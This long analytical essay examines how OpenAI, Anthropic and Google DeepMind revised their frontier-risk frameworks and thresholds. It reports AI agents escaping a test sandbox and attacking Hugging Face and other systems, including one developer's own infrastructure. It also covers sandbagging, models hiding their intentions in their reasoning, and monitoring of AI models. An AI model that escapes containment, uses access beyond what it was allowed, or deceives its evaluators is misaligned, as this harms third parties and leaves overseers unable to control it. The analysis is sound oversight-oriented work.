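Anthropic addresses sabotage through risk reports, and published a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. A risk report argues from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. For sabotage, it assesses whether the model has harmful aims, whether it could pursue them unnoticed, and what it could do with its access. This partly avoids the problem that kept sandbagging and related hazards off OpenAI's main list, because an argument can combine many kinds of evidence and doesn't need one reliable score. However, outsiders find an argument harder to check than a score, and it gives them no obvious threshold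 for judging when a model has become too dangerous.

OpenAI returned to the hazard in a different way, by listing loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. This is the companion document it wrote to satisfy regulators. The framework defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls. It sets three tiers, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can hide its actions. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

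OpenAI called these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. When it published the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks. The hazard therefore had tiers in this document but was still a set of research topics in the Preparedness Framework.

### What happened in July 2026

In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI says it learned that it had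 lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the model as trying to complete a task when it attacked. The agents had an assignment but used means that OpenAI had not authorised. In the scenario behind autonomous replication, by contrast, the model's goal is to survive.

The table compares the attack with the relevant categories that OpenAI had in force that month.

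| Category | Status in July 2026 | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Yes, as an act, although no human attacker directed it |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | Closely: a long series of actions amounting to a cyberattack without human direction |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Partly: the agents got out of an environment meant to contain them |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Poorly: the agents could attack without setting up copies that survived elsewhere |
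| Sandbagging | Research | No clear connection |
| Loss of control | Exploratory tiers in the companion document | Yes, because the agents evaded their developer's controls |

OpenAI had identified this kind of event fifteen months before the July attack, using a cyberattack as its example, but had decided that the hazard was not ready for thresholds. The attack therefore does not illustrate a failure to anticipate the hazard.

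Cyberattack was a Tracked Category, but OpenAI's framework restricts only a model's release at the High threshold. It doesn't restrict development until the Critical threshold. This makes sense if the danger comes from customers, who can't misuse a model they don't have, but less sense if it comes from the model, which can act as soon as testers give it tools.

The companion document had a similar gap. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases" where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The July models arguably met that condition. OpenAI had also written in the document that it ran models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricted their access to outside networks by default.

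The attack is weaker evidence of the models' stealth than it might seem. Constantin reports, citing an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. An unmonitored model can go unnoticed without any skill at hiding, so the delay in discovering the attack does not show that the model reached Tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI's tiers describe a model's capabilities, but the outcome in July also depended on the company's failure to monitor the model.

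The attack also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and is better counted as a near miss. It showed that hundreds of agents could carry out a real attack that their developer had not asked for, which is the step in the threat model that looked most speculative in April 2025. It left open whether agents could do the same to a hospital network or a power grid.

### Other incidents, and Anthropic's disclosure

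California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. It says that in another case, experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Of these incidents, this one is closest to Anthropic's idea of sabotage, because the systems belonged to the developer. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

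No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 is hard to interpret because it could include agents that briefly reached one forbidden website as well as agents that attacked a company. Even 80 minor cases would matter for the hazard list, because researchers could use them to build a threat model. They could study what tasks the agents were doing, how the attempts began and which safeguards stopped them.

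On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. AFP reports that three Anthropic models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during testing. Anthropic's framework listed sabotage by then, but the incidents fit that category only loosely. Anthropic describes sabotage as a model abusing access that an organisation has given it, and so raising the chance of a later catastrophe, whereas these three organisations were outsiders. A model that attacks a real company during a test may also have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, in which case its abilities and the test's design matter more than its aims.

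Anthropic's list included the general cause of the incidents, a model acting in ways its developer did not intend, but described a different victim and a different kind of damage. Google DeepMind's misalignment category has the same limitation because it focuses on whether a model can undermine the people who control it, whereas the victims of the 2026 intrusions were third parties.

### OpenAI's rewriting of its framework

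On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its next major model, until that work met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in the post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced broader changes. OpenAI attributed these changes to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

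OpenAI made large changes to its safeguards. For about two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and the results shape its later behaviour) intended for deployed models. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. Constantin reports that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both behaviours belong to the demoted categories.

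The new list of hazards has taken longer. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The next steps came as separate documents:

- On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, with six reports on cases from the previous six months.
- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".
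- On 9 November, it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.
- On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards by stage: containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by 18 November, three months after the announcement, so the April 2025 list still applies. Long-range autonomy remains a Research Category on that list, four months after agents did what the category describes.

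The safety-case proposal may be the most important of these documents for the hazard list. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an aspiration. A safety case, like Anthropic's risk reports, could address sandbagging or undermined safeguards without a numerical threshold for either, because the developer would have to explain why its evidence holds up even if the model is trying to mislead the developer.

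### Whether OpenAI has learned or only reacted

California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes OpenAI as calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions could be right, since nothing quite like the attack had happened before, but OpenAI's own list of hazards contained a fair description of it.

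A large revision after one incident can be rational. Suppose that in April 2025 an analyst gave a 90% probability to the view that serious breakouts are rare, with a 2% chance of one in a given year, and a 10% probability to the view that they are common, with a 50% chance. Her overall estimate for the year was 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7%. If a serious breakout then happened, Bayes' rule would raise her probability that they are common to 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%, and her estimate for the following year to about 37%.

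A developer that reacted without learning would repair the particular failure but keep the reasoning that allowed it. OpenAI demoted all four Research Categories that came out of model autonomy on the reasoning that a hazard with an immature threat model can do without thresholds. If the events of July showed that this reasoning was wrong for long-range autonomy, OpenAI should at least re-examine it for the other three.

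This matters most for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Hugging Face could notice an attack and tell OpenAI about it, but sandbagging has no outside victim to report it, and the immediate result looks like good news. A developer that restores hazards to its framework only after incidents will tend to restore the conspicuous ones and leave those that are harder to notice under study, even if they are more dangerous.

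Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models grow more capable, and not solely as a response to the breach. Growing capability bears on the hazard itself, so it is a better reason for revision than one embarrassing event. OpenAI also blamed the framework's age, since most of it dates from 2023, but that explanation is wrong for this hazard, because the 2023 edition tracked model autonomy and set levels for it, which OpenAI removed in 2025.

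The original split was already weak on consistency, because self-improvement kept its thresholds even though OpenAI itself found the consequences hard to predict. The new monitoring weakens it further, because if OpenAI can detect deception and attempts to get around safeguards well enough to alert someone within half an hour, it can measure them to some extent. OpenAI could answer that detecting an attempt is easier than measuring an ability, and that monitoring has limits. As AFP points out, OpenAI's own researchers found in 2025 that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning if it knows people are monitoring it. That finding is a good reason to be cautious about the measurements, but it also makes the hazard look more serious.

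The timing test gives different results for the two revisions. In April 2025 OpenAI had published no result that put a model near the old High level for autonomy, so the demotion does not look like an attempt to avoid a threshold that a model was about to cross. The current rewrite is easier to suspect, because OpenAI announced it just after finding preliminary evidence that Astra might meet a Critical threshold. So far, though, OpenAI has increased protection, including through pauses and expensive monitoring. When the new edition appears, readers can check whether its wording would still place Astra at Critical, as OpenAI did in September.

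OpenAI did some of the research it promised on the demoted hazards, and has published findings on models that scheme or hide their reasoning. But it hadn't stated what finding would promote a Research Category, so nothing obliged it to act on that work. It has also become harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for each hazard. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, reported on 17 August that a restructuring had ended the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that team's framework. In May, OpenAI had listed its Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to the companion document. Other staff may have taken over the team's work.

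Outside assessors may fill part of this gap. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo's study covers much of what OpenAI means by undermining safeguards, so Apollo will test independently for this hazard before OpenAI sets a threshold for it.

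OpenAI's record on traceability is mixed. It announced the 2025 split and listed every piece, but it has been slower to disclose incidents. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In its September reporting scheme, OpenAI promises to lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure that a case matters. California nevertheless accuses the company of withholding details of the 80 cases. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

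OpenAI had left long-range autonomy and sandbagging in its Research Categories because it considered the threat models immature. That is harder to argue if every major developer has identified the problem. In a new framework, OpenAI could make long-range autonomy a Tracked Category and apply its safeguards from the first test in which a model has tools. It could also specify what evidence of sandbagging would make it stop trusting its other results. Leaving either hazard in the Research Categories might still be defensible, but OpenAI would need a reason that takes account of what happened in July.

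## Thresholds for automated AI research, reworded as models approached them

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all still had a threshold for AI that automates AI research after they demoted autonomous replication. Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. The largest change came in February 2026, two weeks after the company wrote that it was having difficulty showing that its latest model was below the old threshold.

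### Why faster research counts as a hazard

Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it added the threshold for automated AI research because such models could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than the company could evaluate the new risks. The concern is about those later advances, since a model harms nobody just by writing code for its successor.

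Suppose a laboratory study of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes six months. If AI progress doubles in speed, the newest models will be a year's normal progress ahead of the tested model by the time the study ends. Anthropic already has a milder form of this problem, because more powerful models are available by the time its laboratory studies finish.

A model that does much of a developer's research may also do much of its safety research, including the analysis that people use to decide whether the model is safe. A misaligned model could manipulate that evidence. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its threat models for automated research mostly involve sabotage by AI systems within the company and generally don't depend on anyone stealing a model.

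Anthropic's threshold covers AI research and also energy, robotics and weapons development, where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, the company tests models only on AI research, where it expects them to be strongest and finds them easier to assess.

### From two levels to one

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework treated two abilities together, and version 2.1 separated them into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

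A model at the lower level needed protection against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. A model at the upper level needed at least enough security to stop theft by states.

Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if its testers couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. For AI research, the testers could assume that a model was below both thresholds if it hadn't reached the checkpoint for software tasks. Once a model passed that checkpoint, they had to judge whether it could replace a junior researcher, which is much harder to assess.

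On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.5 and had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect without the lower level. It has one threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified the threshold in April, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and revised it again in July.

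| Version | What crosses the threshold | The line compared with the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | A model that can significantly advance AI development | New |
| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | Lower level: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | About the same, with separate safeguards for each level |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Much higher for the first line a model meets; about the same for the upper level |
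| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress compared with the rate expected without AI's help | Higher or lower, depending on the rate without AI's help |
| 3.4 (Jul 2026) | Revised again | Not stated in the companion document's changelog |

### Whether the line rose or fell

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework raised the first threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 would have imposed new duties once a model could do everything a junior researcher does. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could automate every junior research job and still be below the threshold if progress depended more on senior researchers' ideas or on how many computer chips the company had.

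The upper level stayed in roughly the same place but became less exact. In version 2.2 Anthropic had defined it by effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times, and that improvements made after the main training were worth 3 times:

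4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

Two years of such progress is 35², or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The result is less precise than it looks because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would give about 550 times, and a factor of 4 about 2,200 times. Outsiders could still see from the calculation what Anthropic was measuring and dispute the inputs. Version 3.0 kept the comparison with 2018–2024 but left out the calculation.

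According to Anthropic, readers soon found that the new wording could mean either an AI that doubles the rate of progress or one that doubles the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1.

The two readings are far apart if research has diminishing returns. Suppose that the rate of progress grows with research labour (L) to the power 0.5:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.5

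Doubling everyone's productivity is then like doubling the number of researchers, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. To double the rate, researchers would have to become four times as productive. The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the gap between the readings depends heavily on it.

| Exponent (illustrative) | Rate of progress if researchers become twice as productive | Productivity needed to double the rate of progress |
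|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 10 times |

In a footnote to version 3.1, Anthropic illustrates the difference between doubling the rate of progress and doubling researchers' productivity. It supposes that effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, 3-fold from computing power and 3-fold from better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling researchers' productivity would produce only about 22-fold growth.

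For anyone who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity, the clarification raised the threshold considerably. But Anthropic has good evidence that it meant the rate of progress all along. Since at least version 2.2, it had defined the upper level by growth in effective compute, which is a measure of progress.

Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, which Anthropic did not mention on its policy page. Version 3.0 compared progress with the 2018–2024 rate, while version 3.1 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed nothing significant to the research. Counting only computing power and algorithms, progress in 2018–2024 was 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold a year, which compounds to about 138-fold over two years. If the rate without AI's help is now 9-fold a year, as in the footnote, the new threshold is 81-fold, which is lower than the old one. If heavy investment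 has pushed that rate up to 20-fold, the new threshold is 400-fold, which is much higher.

Two other changes in version 3.1 probably make the threshold a little easier to cross. A model now also crosses it if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, even if progress hasn't doubled. And if progress has doubled, Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, which is a low standard of proof.

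When Anthropic revised its framework on 8 July, it published a redline of version 3.4, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. It made matching changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, the companion document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Zhu reproduces that document's changelog, which shows that Anthropic revised the tiers on 2 March, six days after version 3.0. On 8 June, more than nine weeks after it had clarified the main framework, Anthropic revised the tier for automated research to reflect the threat model better and to clarify how the threshold works. It revised the tier again on 24 July to match version 3.4. The entries don't show whether these revisions raised or lowered the threshold, and Anthropic has withdrawn the companion document's earlier versions, so readers cannot compare them.

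### The problem of measuring a doubling

A threshold based on the rate of progress is hard to apply because nobody observes that rate directly. Developers see a series of models, each better at some things than others, and have to summarize their progress in a single number. They also have to decide how long a faster period must last before it counts. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows about 1.7 times in three months, and at double speed it would grow 3 times. One unusually good model could account for that difference, so a developer would want to see the faster rate continue before concluding that the rate of progress had doubled.

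Waiting for better evidence is risky because a year of doubled progress brings two years' worth of new abilities. Anthropic partly avoids this risk by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The baseline in version 3.1 is harder still to establish than the rate of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, which anyone can estimate. A developer whose researchers already use AI every day can't observe how fast they would work without it, so the developer has to rely on surveys, experiments or judgement. Two careful analysts could agree on how fast AI is progressing and still disagree about whether that is twice the rate without AI.

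Although harder to verify, the definition in version 3.1 fits the hazard better because it compares progress with what would have happened without AI's help. Suppose AI progress doubled in speed because investors paid for twice as many chips. Under the definition in version 2.2, that could have crossed the upper level even if AI had contributed nothing. The speedup would be worrying for other reasons, but it would not create the feedback loop Anthropic fears, in which better models make research faster and faster research produces better models.

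### Google DeepMind's deletions

Google DeepMind did the opposite when it dropped its example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. Zhu quotes another change in the same revision, from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to one that "has been used" to do so.

Cutting "can" probably matters more than removing the number. A model able to double the rate of research would have crossed the old threshold even if Google hadn't yet used it. Under the new wording, it crosses only after people have used it and progress has accelerated. The new threshold is therefore higher and much less useful as a warning, because Google learns that it needs stronger safeguards only once the acceleration has begun.

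It is harder to tell whether Google raised or lowered its threshold when it removed the number, because "substantially accelerating" could mean 1.5 times as fast or 3 times. Removing the dates could raise the threshold if Google now includes recent, faster years in its "historical rates". Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but it made this one less precise by removing its only figure.

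Google and Anthropic both used a doubling of the historical rate as a threshold for the same hazard. Google has since dropped it, while Anthropic has kept it and defined it in more detail. If experience had shown that a doubling was the wrong measure, Anthropic would have had reason to drop it too. Google may have had a good reason for the change, such as doubts about whether anyone could measure the historical rate, but it did not give one in its announcement.

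### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Only one of the three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its framework in February 2026 is about measurement. The company had found thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models were in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", clearly close to a threshold but not certain to have passed it. Its main example is biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests. These results undermine any strong argument that the risk is low, but they do not show that it is high.

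Anthropic's other reasons concern what a company can do alone. Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards the old framework implied for later models might be impossible without help from others. Anthropic cites RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, the world could become less safe.

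In version 3.0 Anthropic therefore separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by states into the second group. Anthropic itself promised research into better security, full records of its AI development and closer testing of its models' behaviour. The threshold for automated research still triggers Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. If one of its models crosses the threshold while Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, the company will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

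Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, because a company that only wanted to avoid the burden could have written weak definitions and few people would have noticed.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, say they disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, which they think makes the company more likely to release a dangerous model. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

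They still accept much of Anthropic's argument. If the company paused alone, it could lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and relied on a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But they think this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one that the company would not follow in practice.

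Williams and Freund, who criticize the rewrite, reasonably argue that if no company can act safely alone, Anthropic should push harder for governments to set binding rules for all of them, and that its efforts so far fall short of what its own reasoning requires. They also note that the new system relies mostly on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals, grading its own progress and deciding what to redact.

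They record that Anthropic dropped the affirmative case for automated research when it removed the lower threshold. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining threshold, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis as an affirmative case.

### The timing of the changes

The dates look bad for Anthropic. Under version 2.2, it had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. On 10 February it reported that showing this was becoming difficult, and by 24 February it had removed the threshold. Rewriting the entire framework presumably took months, so Anthropic would have been working on it while already having trouble with the threshold. It also acknowledged that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

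Williams and Freund report that Anthropic defended the rewrite partly by arguing that the old framework gave it a perverse incentive. Crossing a threshold would bring costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. If so, Anthropic's staff were under that incentive when they decided, by an admittedly subjective assessment, that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

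But reaching the lower level would have added little to Anthropic's obligations, so a company trying to lighten them would have had more to gain elsewhere. Anthropic had introduced the required security standard for relevant models in May 2025, and it was already writing sabotage reports that covered much of what an affirmative case would. It published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that model's result. Declaring that the model had crossed the threshold would mainly have made a voluntary report compulsory and required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

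Version 3.0 also replaced the lower level with a sabotage threshold, which depends on a model's access as well as its abilities. The new threshold is closer to the danger Anthropic had described in 2025, and is arguably a better measure of the sabotage threat. A model can corrupt a safety test without matching a junior researcher in every respect, and even a model that does match one can't do much damage without access.

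The case that Anthropic revised its thresholds because it had learned something is therefore fairly good for the lower level, whose measure was failing and whose removal saved the company little. It is weaker for the upper level. Anthropic left that threshold about where it was but dropped its own obligation to have security against state attackers by the time a model reached it. It did so because it had concluded that it couldn't meet the requirement alone and that competitors would not wait, not because of new evidence about automated research. That judgement may be sound, but Anthropic made it before the requirement took effect.

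The idea that a vague threshold became precise as evidence came in fits version 3.1 better than version 3.0. In February Anthropic replaced a worked calculation with a phrase that readers could not interpret with confidence, and in April it corrected this. The correction favoured the more demanding reading, which a company wanting flexibility would have preferred, but it also matched the definition Anthropic had published a year earlier, when its models were less capable.

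The pace of revision is another reason for caution. Anthropic changed this threshold once in the sixteen months after October 2024, then three times between late February and early July 2026. Developers learn most about a threshold when models get close to it, but testers and outside critics can hardly compare one model's result with the next if the definition changes every two or three months. The NASA engineers Vaughan studied had the same difficulty after they began judging new O-ring damage against damage they had already accepted.

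The update that Anthropic is considering may be a clearer test, since UA.News reports that the company may be near the threshold again. If the next version sets the threshold beyond what its models can do by then, with no new evidence about the harm, it will be much harder to believe that the company is only clarifying. Adding an earlier threshold with lighter duties would make that easier to believe. Version 3.0 removed such a threshold but said that adding one might be sensible.

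### Reasons, consistency and the public account

Anthropic partly passes the reason test because one of its reasons, the ambiguity of its measurements, relates to the hazard. Its points about politics and competitors do not, and it openly presented them as limits on what it could do alone. Google fails the test for its threshold change because it gave no specific reason.

Anthropic's handling of automated research is hard to reconcile with its handling of biological weapons. There, it had the same trouble ruling out that a model had reached the lower threshold, but it kept the threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could have done the same for automated research. Its best defense is that the new sabotage threshold covers the more urgent danger, but it did not make that argument when it announced version 3.0.

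It is hard to judge Anthropic's foresight this early, but the company deserves some credit for adding automated AI research as a hazard in 2024, well before it had trouble ruling out that its models had reached the threshold. It has clearly kept the threshold under review, but it has not said who would decide whether to add an earlier one, or by when.

The largest change was the hardest to trace. Anthropic did not mention in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had merged the two levels for AI research, and it published no redline of that revision, so outsiders had to compare the documents to find the change. Anthropic did publish a redline for version 3.1, but it described the revision in two slightly different ways. On its policy page it said the updates did not significantly change the substance, while in the framework's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold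 for automated research.

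## Weapons: from four kinds to chemical and biological

Anthropic also dropped its thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and kept only those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still listed all four. Anthropic did not mention the change in its announcement of version 3.0.

OpenAI had made the same split in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories. Meta had no wider category to narrow. Google DeepMind expanded its coverage in February 2025, from biological weapons alone to all four kinds.

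A developer could keep a wide heading and still test almost entirely for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds puts the wording of six developers side by side. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft referred to all four kinds of weapon. Google's threshold covered help with "dual-use scientific protocols" that makes a mass casualty event more achievable, and it named no weapon.

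### Knowledge and materials

An attacker needs both knowledge and materials to make any of these weapons. An AI model can supply much of the knowledge but almost none of the materials, so its help matters most when the attacker lacks only knowledge.

OpenAI argued that nuclear weapons don't fit this description well. Basic design information is public, but building a working weapon takes considerable expertise, much of it classified. It also requires specialised equipment and fissile material, the fuel of a nuclear explosion. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

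For biological weapons, the Forum describes a model as dangerous when its knowledge and troubleshooting meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. But it adds that information alone may not be enough, since the attacker still needs access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. Biological weapons therefore differ from nuclear weapons in degree.

Suppose a group has a 10% chance of learning what it needs to know by itself and a 40% chance with a model's help. If it has a 50% chance of getting what it needs for a biological weapon, the model raises its overall chance of success from 5% to 20%. If it has a 0.1% chance of getting the materials for a nuclear weapon, the model raises its overall chance from 0.01% to 0.04%. The model quadruples the chance in both cases, but the absolute increase is 500 times larger for the biological weapon. With these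 invented numbers, a nuclear attack would have to do 500 times as much harm as a biological one for the model's help to add the same expected harm.

The argument is much weaker for governments, because a state might already have the materials, or be able to make them, and lack only the expertise. The argument also depends on models being unable to help anyone acquire the materials. OpenAI hasn't ruled out such help, since its definition of the nuclear hazard includes helping someone gain access to a nuclear threat undetected.

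Radiological weapons are a harder case for OpenAI because they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so their makers don't need a secret bomb design or fissile material. OpenAI called the radiological risk "related but distinct" and said it would prioritize nuclear research because nuclear harm is likely to be much more severe. This might mean that a radiological attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but OpenAI didn't say so.

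### Known weapons, novel weapons and state programmes

Anthropic also changed which attackers its weapons thresholds describe. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a threshold for models that help people with basic technical backgrounds and added one for models that substantially help state weapons programmes. Version 3.0 replaced these with thresholds for known and novel weapons, and version 3.3 rewrote the one for novel weapons.

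| Version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, for all four kinds of weapon | New: substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, for all four kinds | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond the existing ones |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | The same people, but only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Significant help to attackers such as expert-backed teams, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | None specific to weapons in the changelog or announcement |
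| 3.3 (May 2026) | Unchanged | Standing in for scarce specialists throughout the work, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "to better track the threat model of concern" |

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds had already separated known threats from novel ones in April 2025. The Forum reported at the time that developers fully agreed only that they should measure how much a model helps low-skilled attackers, so Anthropic's threshold for state programmes went beyond the consensus. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out what safeguards a model at that threshold would need.

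In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons and stopped mentioning state programmes, although an "expert-backed team" could belong to one. Making both changes together needed its own justification, because the argument about materials is weakest for states. One possible reason is that a state with a nuclear programme already employs experts and would gain little from a model, but Anthropic did not make that argument in its changelog or announcement.

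The May 2026 revision is harder to classify as a loosening or a tightening. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still defines a model as crossing the upper threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The baseline for comparison is what that team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as newer models become ordinary tools.

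A model that doubled such a team's speed but couldn't replace the specialist would probably have crossed the threshold in version 3.0, and would not cross the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. So Anthropic raised the ability required and lowered the harm required. The higher ability requirement probably matters more in practice, because models can usually help experts well before they can replace them.

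Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety document published with the model), according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms. I don't think it was one, since each of the models above would fall on the other side of the threshold. The new wording does have more content in Lakatos's sense. Almost any good reference tool "significantly helps" an expert, as the old wording put it, whereas testers can check the new wording by asking specialists whether a model's judgement matches their own.

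### Evidence from laboratories and experts

Anthropic's quick tests can no longer show that the risk from known biological weapons is low, so the company supported a slower study. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work in biology with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

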